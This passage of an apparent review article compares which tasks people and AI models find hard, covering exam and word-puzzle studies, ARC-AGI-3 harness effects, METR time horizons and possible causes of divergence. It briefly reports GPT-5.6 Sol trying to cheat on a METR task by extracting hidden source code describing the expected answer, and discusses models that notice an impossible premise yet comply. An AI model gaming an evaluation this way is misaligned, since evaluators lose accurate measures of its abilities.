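This affects how to read the paper's most striking claim, that models with almost identical accuracy fail at opposite ends of the human scale. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 scored 94.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 93.2%, yet their DRGs were −4.0 and +18.0. These DRGs show that reasoning helped the two models at different points on the scale. They don't establish that the remaining errors also fell at different points, and there were few errors left to compare, about 20 for GPT-5 and 23 for GPT-5.1.

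The DRGs also come from the first step up in reasoning. At the "low" setting, the two models still scored 82.9% and 73.7%. Park and colleagues found that a model's DRG hardly changes at higher settings (the correlation between the lowest and highest settings was 0.94), but a count of each model's final errors by student difficulty would be better evidence.

They also fitted a straight line to each model's error rate against the students', which comes closer to such a count. For GPT-5.1, the slope fell from 0.74 to 0.14 when reasoning was on, which would mean its errors became much less closely related to how hard students found the questions. But the published line reaches an error rate of at most 4.6%, even for a question that every student fails, while the model's average error rate was 6.8%. A fitted line has to pass through the average, so the two figures can't both come from the same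 results.

### Word puzzles and conversations

Three other recent studies compare people and models on questions where people's success depends more on vocabulary or on reading a social situation than it does in exam mathematics.

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared the words that people and models miss in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make words from seven letters and must always include one particular letter. They had results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles, and they tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 in 39 combinations of model and settings. Models tended to miss the words that fewer players found, but the rank correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model.

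Some of the exceptions were very common words. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it in 94% of their attempts. The results for "papa" and "illicit" were similar, and Tuck and Verma suspect that unusual letter patterns are the cause. Thirty of the 39 combinations used Qwen3, the weakest family, but the stronger models usually missed "data" too. The word was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 combinations made 195 attempts, of which only about 12 succeeded. Even if Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini had made all the successful attempts, they would have missed the word in about 33 of their 45 attempts.

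The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because players could look up hints, such as how many words of each length were left, which may have raised their success rates. The models were just asked to list as many words as they could.

Results on Dutch word puzzles can suggest strong disagreement or strong agreement between people and models, depending on which figure is used. Each puzzle in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) has three clues to different meanings of a single Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and nobody solved 43 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of those 43.

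That result doesn't show that the model and people find different puzzles hard. The model solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three people got right, and it was almost six times as likely to fail on the 43 that all three got wrong. Those 43 were about a fifth of the test but accounted for over half of the model's errors. Three attempts are also too few to show that people can't solve a puzzle. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, three people picked at random would all miss it about a third of the time.

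A study of conversations shows how a model's habits can hide the fact that it and people find the same questions hard. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked people and 26 models whether two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other. Every pair was discussing the same sort of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic was little help. Some raters read a transcript, some heard the audio, and others watched the video with sound. Across the 96 clips, human accuracy correlated with the models' average accuracy at 0.56 for audio, 0.34 for video and 0.20 for text.

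The low figure for text comes largely from the models' tendency to answer "strangers". A model that gives this answer nearly every time will be right about most strangers and wrong about most acquaintances, whatever is in the transcript. People's answers were far more balanced. When Girard and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for strangers and acquaintances, the correlation for text rose to 0.61, the highest of the three. People who read the transcripts were right only half the time, the same as guessing, so this suggests that the same transcripts misled both people and models, not that both were good at the easy ones.

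| Study | Sample | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 339 exam questions with nationwide student error rates | Variation in average model accuracy explained by student error rate | 27% without reasoning, 18% with it |
| Tuck and Verma | 2,710 answers from 58 word puzzles, 10,000 players per puzzle | Rank correlation between players' and models' failures, by model | 0.28 to 0.42 |
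| van Noord and Voors | 200 Dutch puzzles, three people per puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, by whether people solved the puzzle | 72.5% if nobody did, 95.3% if all three did |
| Girard and colleagues | 96 clips, 25 to 35 raters per clip in each format | Correlation between human and average model accuracy | Audio 0.56, video 0.34, text 0.20 |
| Girard and colleagues | The same clips, with strangers and acquaintances separate | The same | Audio 0.58, video 0.44, text 0.61 |

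### Tasks chosen because people can solve them

Some tests are designed to show where people and models differ in what they find hard. The best known is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its yearly competition, states that tasks in every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

People don't find all of these tasks easy. More than 400 people tried ARC-AGI-2, the second version, and the average person scored 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this research. About 75% of the people who attempted a given task solved it. The often-quoted human score of 100% is for panels of people, and means that at least one person could solve each task. The winning AI system in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, but entrants had tight limits on computing power.

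ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later the picture was completely different:

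| System | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, March 2026 | As reported at launch | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official score | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents. Both results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

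Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the two models used different software.

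The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gained from the same change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With a harness that retained its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

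Tests like *Humanity's First Exam* over-represent disagreement by design. A low score when such a test launches is also weak evidence about what models will find hard a few months later, or with different software. For example, an overseer who learned in March that models couldn't play unfamiliar games would have been badly out of date by September.

### Why some studies find agreement and others don't

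These studies differ in three ways that affect their results, apart from any real difference between people and models.

A wider range of difficulty raises the correlation between what people and models find hard. Zhou and colleagues' anagrams and sums covered a very wide range, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The Korean exam had a narrower range because student error rates exist only for questions worth three or four points, which tend to be harder than the rest. The range is narrowest in ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every game, so a comparison would need a finer measure of human difficulty, such as the number of actions they take.

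A model's strength also changes the result, and in a way that depends on the measure. The Dutch puzzles show this well because van Noord and Voors tested weak and strong models on the same items:

| Model | Error rate where nobody was right | Error rate where all three people were right | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.5% | 91.8% | 4.7 points | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 21.1% | 47.5 points | 3.3 |
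| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 4.7% | 22.8 points | 5.9 |

Mistral 7B gets almost every item wrong, so its errors show little relation to what people find hard. The difference in error rate between items that people find hard and items they find easy is largest for GPT-4.1 and much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the ratio of the two rates is largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio is probably more useful for deciding which answers to check, because it shows how many times more common errors are on the hard items. The error rate on easy items also matters, because it determines how many errors remain among the answers that nobody checks.

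Correlations have a similar problem with very weak and very strong models. Suppose a study records only whether a model found each word in the Spelling Bee. If the model finds 23% of the words, as the largest Qwen3 model did at its best, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.73, even if those are the words that the most players find. For a model that finds 57%, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, the limit is about 0.86. This could account for some of the gap between Qwen3's correlations of about 0.3 and Claude's 0.42.

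Pooling several models usually makes agreement look stronger, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Imagine 25 models whose results each correlate with human difficulty at 0.3 and with one another at 0.4. The correlation between human difficulty and their average result is

0.3 × √(25 / (1 + 24 × 0.4)) ≈ 0.46

although no single model has become any more like people. The figures for the Korean exam and for the conversations are averages of this kind, while the Spelling Bee figures describe one model at a time, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. An overseer normally has to check the work of one particular model, and for that purpose a pooled correlation is likely to be too optimistic.

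## Human working time as a measure of difficulty for AI agents

Most exam questions take people a few minutes. AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a command line so they can work through tasks on their own, now attempt jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Human error rates on such jobs are expensive to collect because every attempt takes hours of a professional's time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete a task, and estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

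### The curve behind the time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They fit this curve to each model's results:

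P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Test designers normally estimate an item's difficulty from test-takers' results. Kwa and colleagues instead set it in advance from human time, so their curve gives a model the same chance of success on any two tasks that take people equally long. The method therefore assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.

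METR estimates that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. Taking 16 hours as exact, b is ln 4 / log₂(16/3.1), or about 0.59. A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than the 16-hour horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.59 × 4)), or about 91%, which means roughly one failure in eleven attempts.

| Human time | Predicted failure rate |
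|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1% |
| 15 minutes | 3% |
| 1 hour | 9% |
| 3.1 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with the tasks it was using. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, illustrates the problem using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours for that model, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left few tasks that could show where it would fail.

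This uncertainty has less effect on the prediction for one-hour tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, the model would fail about one in nine of these tasks instead of one in eleven. The prediction depends more on the 80% horizon, which the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts at 4 hours for the same model. That would mean one failure in 17.

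Two models with the same 50% horizon can also have quite different success rates on shorter tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, both on METR's older set of tasks. The curve through those points implies that Opus 4.5 fails 29% of one-hour tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' results, the 80% horizon was usually between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon one fifth as long, it would fail about 20% of one-hour tasks.

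Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% bar doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Estimating that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and any broken tasks could distort the result. The 1% figure in the table is therefore an extrapolation, and a supervisor shouldn't treat four minutes as a safe task length.

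### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a shell script from a list of four files takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Human time explained about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. Student error rates on the Korean entrance exam explained only 18% to 27%.

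Much of that difference probably comes from the wide range of tasks, since the longest takes people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. If the tasks had only a quarter of that spread on the logarithmic scale, the 83% would drop to about 23% under the standard assumptions. Like the exam figures, the 83% also describes an average over many models, so it is probably too high for any single model.

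Among tasks of similar length, human time is a much weaker guide to whether a model will succeed. METR tested GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at some length doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length, and trying again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

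Some of these tasks are hard for models in general. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, and that a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction. METR (2026) considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time, and thought this was relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their existing intervals. This gives some reassurance about the horizons, but it doesn't help predict how hard a single task will be for a model.

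Messy tasks are harder for models than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. At a given length, models did worse on messier tasks, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. The agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

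Even the messier test tasks are tidier than most real work. A program scores them all, none involves other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His objection is weaker when human time is used only to rank well-specified software tasks by how likely an agent is to fail.

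Automatic scoring can also count a failure as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Horizons also differ between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data than for software. Horizons in these domains also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a horizon measured on software can't be applied to legal drafting or bookkeeping.

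### Where the human times come from

For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Kwa and colleagues list 169 tasks, 148 of which have times based on human attempts. Researchers estimated the times for the other 21, partly from how long similar tasks take.

Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Seven of the original long tasks came from RE-Bench, which gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so the eight hours is a time limit rather than a measure of how long they needed.

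People also failed many of the longer tasks. Only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and the success rate for the longest ones was often below half. Leaving out the failures makes these tasks look shorter than they are, because the average excludes anyone who would have needed two days. By METR's method, the people had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early.

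*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's success rates at each task length, instead of with a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. That would be a fairer test of whether a model has caught up with people. But it wouldn't help a supervisor much, because an agent that fails 40% of day-long tasks needs watching even if human contractors fail more of them.

The time labels in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues from open-source projects, are annotators' estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They therefore measure perceived difficulty rather than recorded working time. Kwa and colleagues found that annotators underestimated the time contractors needed, particularly on the easiest issues. Weak models solve mainly easy issues, so their horizons come out too short and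 later progress looks too fast. With these labels, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published in November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The times people would need for the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the newest horizons may depend more on judgement than the older ones did.

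The same update included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably doesn't take a person very long, so the length of the task is unlikely to explain why models did worse.

### Test tasks and everyday work

METR's contractors start without any knowledge of the project, unlike the people who normally do the work. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a few issues from METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The three models they tested had success rates consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This was a small test with models from 2024, but it suggests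 that a newcomer's time predicts a model's success better than the time of someone who knows the project.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October 2026, the estimated share of the company's own research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Fitting a curve to the two October figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to test how well the curve fits, so the 80% figure is a rough extrapolation.

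Naam also gets a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success for OpenAI, using a different method. He used OpenAI's longer series and raised the result to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. From similar data at Google, he gets about nine minutes. Both figures are his readings of company data. He compares them with benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long, which are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability.

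The extrapolation explains some of that gap. The 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview is only about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, and the difference between contractors and maintainers could explain a factor of that size. However, OpenAI's agents in October ran on newer models than Mythos Preview, so their benchmark horizon was probably longer than 3.1 hours. Untidy work is a likely reason for the rest of the gap. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents finish unaided at work, but they don't establish exactly by how much.

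Agents' success at OpenAI varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% on launching them and 25% on writing code to run and serve models. On the curve through the October figures, a task would have to be about 40 times as long for success to fall from 79% to 25%. Monitoring tasks may well be shorter, which would explain part of the difference. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the data, also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The rise since March may therefore understate or overstate how much the agents improved.

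### What a supervisor can infer from an hour's work

Suppose a supervisor thinks a task would take a person an hour. The chance that an agent fails depends on what kind of hour that is:

| Basis for the estimate | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's curve, an hour for a newcomer | 9% |
| The same curve, an hour for a maintainer that takes a newcomer 5 hours | 27% |
| The same curve, an hour for a maintainer that takes a newcomer 18 hours | 52% |
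| Curve through OpenAI's October figures | 37% |

Supervisors usually know their own projects, so their estimates are closer to a maintainer's time than to a newcomer's. For them, an assumed failure rate of one in eleven is probably too optimistic. Roughly one in four to one in two is safer until they have their own results. Newer models should do better on tidy software tasks, but nobody has shown that they do better across other kinds of work.

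Human time is most useful for comparing tasks of very different lengths. A supervisor can rely on an agent being much more likely to finish a five-minute fix than a two-day project. But Mythos Preview's predicted failure rate rises only from 9% for a one-hour task to 15% for a two-hour task, and the kind of work or a missing piece of information could easily matter more than that difference. For tasks this close in length, an agent's record on similar tasks is likely to be a better guide, since Kwa and colleagues found that a model's results within a family of similar tasks tend to be correlated.

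## Why the two orders of difficulty differ

People and AI models can agree on which of two mazes is harder but disagree on whether mazes are harder than sums. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) found this pattern when they gave 100 small puzzles of five types to people recruited online and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Nearly everyone could solve the puzzles, so the researchers measured difficulty by how long people took and how many reasoning tokens the models wrote.

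Within each type of puzzle, the time people took and the amount of reasoning the models used had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.72, depending on the model. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles that involved making 24 from four given numbers took people the longest but required the least reasoning from the models. Mazes required the most reasoning from the models but were easier than average for people.

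An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a person needs 60 and 90 seconds for two sums, and 20 and 30 seconds for two mazes. A model writes 200 and 300 tokens for the sums, and 800 and 1,200 for the mazes. Within each pair, the second puzzle takes the person more time and the model more tokens. Across all four puzzles, however, the sums take the person the most time but the model the fewest tokens.

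Reasoning length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a model may write more about a maze because it has to spell out a path. Still, the result suggests that explaining why the two orders differ mainly means explaining why whole kinds of task rank higher in one order than in the other.

### Skills that evolution made effortless

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People are bad at arithmetic, so it feels hard to them. Seeing feels easy because they inherit an excellent visual system, which an engineer has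 to build from nothing.

Epoch AI, a research institute, defends a narrower version that covers only tasks the brain handles with highly optimised algorithms. These tasks have to be old in evolutionary time.

Some recent results fit this explanation. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the tedious tasks that economists give participants in experiments to make them exert effort. The models got every addition right but did poorly at counting zeros, which economists consider less demanding. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, agents scored well on only 11.1% of the tasks that should take a person under half an hour. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of perceiving and interacting with the screen. But 76.3% of the tasks that should take a person over two hours were also hard for the agents, so the two orders of difficulty differed mainly on the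 tasks that are easiest for people.

All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody can change what evolution optimised and see what happens. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the paradox measurable. One of its measures is how much people differ in their ability at a task, on the reasoning that evolution has left little variation in old skills. Another is the amount of available data, which is a separate explanation for the same pattern.

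The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those tasks, the rest are bound to show a negative relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. He also points to computer vision, which people cited as an example of the paradox until deep learning brought rapid progress around 2012.

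His objection is a convincing argument against a general rule that what is easy for people is hard for AI. On exam questions and word puzzles, the relation between human and model difficulty is weak but positive. The five puzzle types that Wang and colleagues chose can't establish a general rule either. Evolution may explain why people find mazes easy, but what is hard for a model depends on how its developers built and trained it.

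### Gaps in the training data

A language model learns most of its facts from text, while people also learn from conversation, television and shopping. A model is therefore likely to be unreliable about things that people seldom write down. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 openly downloadable models on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics, with beginner, intermediate and expert questions on each. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly answered one about what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant.

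Across all topics, the models' accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 52% at the next level and 48% on expert questions, so the questions meant to be harder for people were also harder for models. Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics where the models scored lowest, including French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. The people scored higher than the models, and their accuracy fell steadily from beginner to expert questions. The models stayed close to 25% at every level, about what they would get by guessing among four options.

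Much of the flat line comes from how Mosolova and Seddah chose the topics. If a topic's average accuracy is already near 25%, it can't fall much from one level to the next without dropping below chance. The flat line is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the model lacks knowledge of the whole topic, which would make beginner questions as hard for it as expert ones. Mosolova and Seddah also acknowledge that five colleagues from one institute are a small comparison group.

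Their experiment with web search is better evidence. Web search raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 47% to 79% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 51% to 63%, which suggests that many of the errors came from missing information. Some of the gain may instead have come from searches that found the quiz questions with their answers, since the questions are freely available online.

A fact can also be in the training data and still be hard for a model to retrieve. Mosolova and Seddah asked models 3,300 of the questions in six languages. On 52% of them, the average model was right in some languages and wrong in others. Guessing accounts for part of this inconsistency. A model that guessed independently in each language would be inconsistent on 82% of the questions.

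### Text that arrives as tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. A common word is often a single token, so the model receives one number and no letters. A misspelled word usually breaks into several fragments. A person easily recognises "finnaly" as "finally", but the model may receive the two spellings as sequences of numbers with nothing in common. It has to learn from other text how words are spelled and which odd fragments stand for which words.

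This should make spelling, counting letters and reading children's writing harder for models than for people. It may be why models missed "data" in the Spelling Bee, although Tuck and Verma didn't isolate the cause.

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions, and asked whether models did better on the questions where human raters agreed with one another. The estimated effect was zero, although one would expect a positive effect because a model can't agree closely with raters who disagree among themselves. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were the hardest for the models. With only ten questions, the 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

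The evidence that tokens are the cause is weaker. Agreement with human raters was highest for models with medium-sized vocabularies. Hardy suggests that small vocabularies break misspellings into too many pieces, while large ones contain rare tokens that the model has hardly seen in training. He also warns that vocabulary size correlates with other differences between model families. Models also did worse on reading questions than on science questions, and spelling is unlikely to explain that, since children presumably misspell words in both.

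Hardy changed the tokens directly in one small experiment, by adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt. The model then wrote very different documents, although the meaning of the prompt was the same. Wang and colleagues found that mirroring a Sudoku or Minesweeper board strongly affected which of the correct answers models chose, but had little effect on people's choices. Both experiments show that models are sensitive to format, but not that the format made the task harder. A direct test would give a model the same words whole and letter by letter, and compare its spelling errors.

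### Misleading cues

A model may have the knowledge it needs and still respond to the wrong part of the question. In the car-wash riddle, "50 metres" makes the question look like one about distance, and the usual answer for a short distance is to walk. Wu and colleagues built their questions the same way, surrounding an impossible plan with numbers that suggest a calculation. These plans include carrying water with a slotted spoon and paying with a photograph of banknotes.

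The table gives results for five of their 12 models.

| Model | Noticed and refused | Went ahead without objecting | Noticed but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that made a model fail. They also didn't test people. Such cues can mislead people too, as when 28.5% of respondents chose walking in Wunderlich's poll.

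Models did worse on questions with more distracting numbers, but something else about those questions could have made them harder. Prompt experiments are more informative because they hold the question fixed. Wu and colleagues added an instruction to check first whether the task was feasible, and both models they tried it on improved substantially. Jo's prompts for the car-wash riddle had the same effect. However, every question in Wu and colleagues' set has an impossible premise, so we can't tell from their results whether the instruction also makes models object to sensible requests.

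They also took cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing suppresses knowledge the models already have. This is well supported for the cases they retested, but they didn't retest cases where the models complied without objecting, so we don't know whether the models had the relevant knowledge in those.

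### What training rewards

When a model detects the problem but complies anyway, this looks more like a habit from training than a mistake about spoons. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A model that guesses at random among four options scores a quarter of a point on average, so training on such scores teaches it to guess rather than decline. If the test deducted a third of a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score no better than declining. Training that rewards guessing makes questions with no good answer hard for models, because the right response to those questions is to object.

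Zhou and colleagues found that instruction-trained models gave wrong answers where earlier ones gave no usable answer, which fits this account. The differences between models in the table also fit. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without objecting at about the same rate, but GLM-5.1 complied after noticing the problem on 44.0% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. A gap that large between two capable models suggests that developers' choices matter, though the models also differ in many other ways.

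Training may also favour hard problems over easy ones. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that models improve where training data and benchmarks are plentiful and stall where they are scarce. They asked leading models from late 2025 to write a web app with three chess positions, each allowing the player to give checkmate in one move. The models wrote the hundreds of lines of code competently, but usually included positions that break the rules of chess. Mineault and colleagues think the models lack practice at monitoring their own work, because people mostly do this silently and it seldom appears in text.

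Narayanan makes a related point about feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and immediately learn which moves won, while nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an experiment that changed what training rewarded and measured which tasks became easier.

### Rare words are hard for both

Gaps in the training data should make people and models find different things hard only where something is rare in text but common in life, or the reverse. A word that is rare in both text and life should be hard for people and models alike. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested models on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pairs covered 67 grammatical patterns and varied in how common their words were. The rarest words occur less than about once in six million words.

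Models were only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate with very rare words than with common ones, depending on the model. The losses were much larger where the grammar depends on a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, but telling them apart requires knowing that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object.

Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. In patterns where the models got worse with rare words, people did too. They decided correctly on about 82% of the pairs with common words and 59% of those with very rare ones, where they more often said they couldn't decide because they didn't know a word. The models, which had to choose, fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. If people had guessed whenever they couldn't decide, their score would have fallen from about 90% to about 75%. In patterns where the models held steady,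 people also held steady.

White and Arase changed word frequency deliberately, so their results are stronger evidence about models than a correlation would be. They are more cautious about the human results, which they treat as a check on their sentences. Some sentences with rare words were ambiguous. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two people had judged as intended, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

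The study also provides evidence against token count as the explanation for the overall decline. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, but the decline remained when White and Arase compared sentences with the same number of tokens.

### Which causes should weaken

A cause that depends on a model's ability should matter less as models improve, but a cause built into the input format or the training rewards could persist in a very capable model.

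| Cause | Best evidence | Should it weaken as models improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that evolution made effortless | Comparisons between kinds of task | Yes, as models get better at perception |
| Gaps in training data | Experiment: adding web search | Partly, since new and unwritten facts will still be missing |
| Tokens | Correlation with vocabulary size | Only indirectly, unless the input format changes |
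| Misleading cues | Experiment: changing the prompt | Yes, if models check a question's premises before answering |
| Training rewards | Argument and comparisons between models | Only if developers change the rewards |

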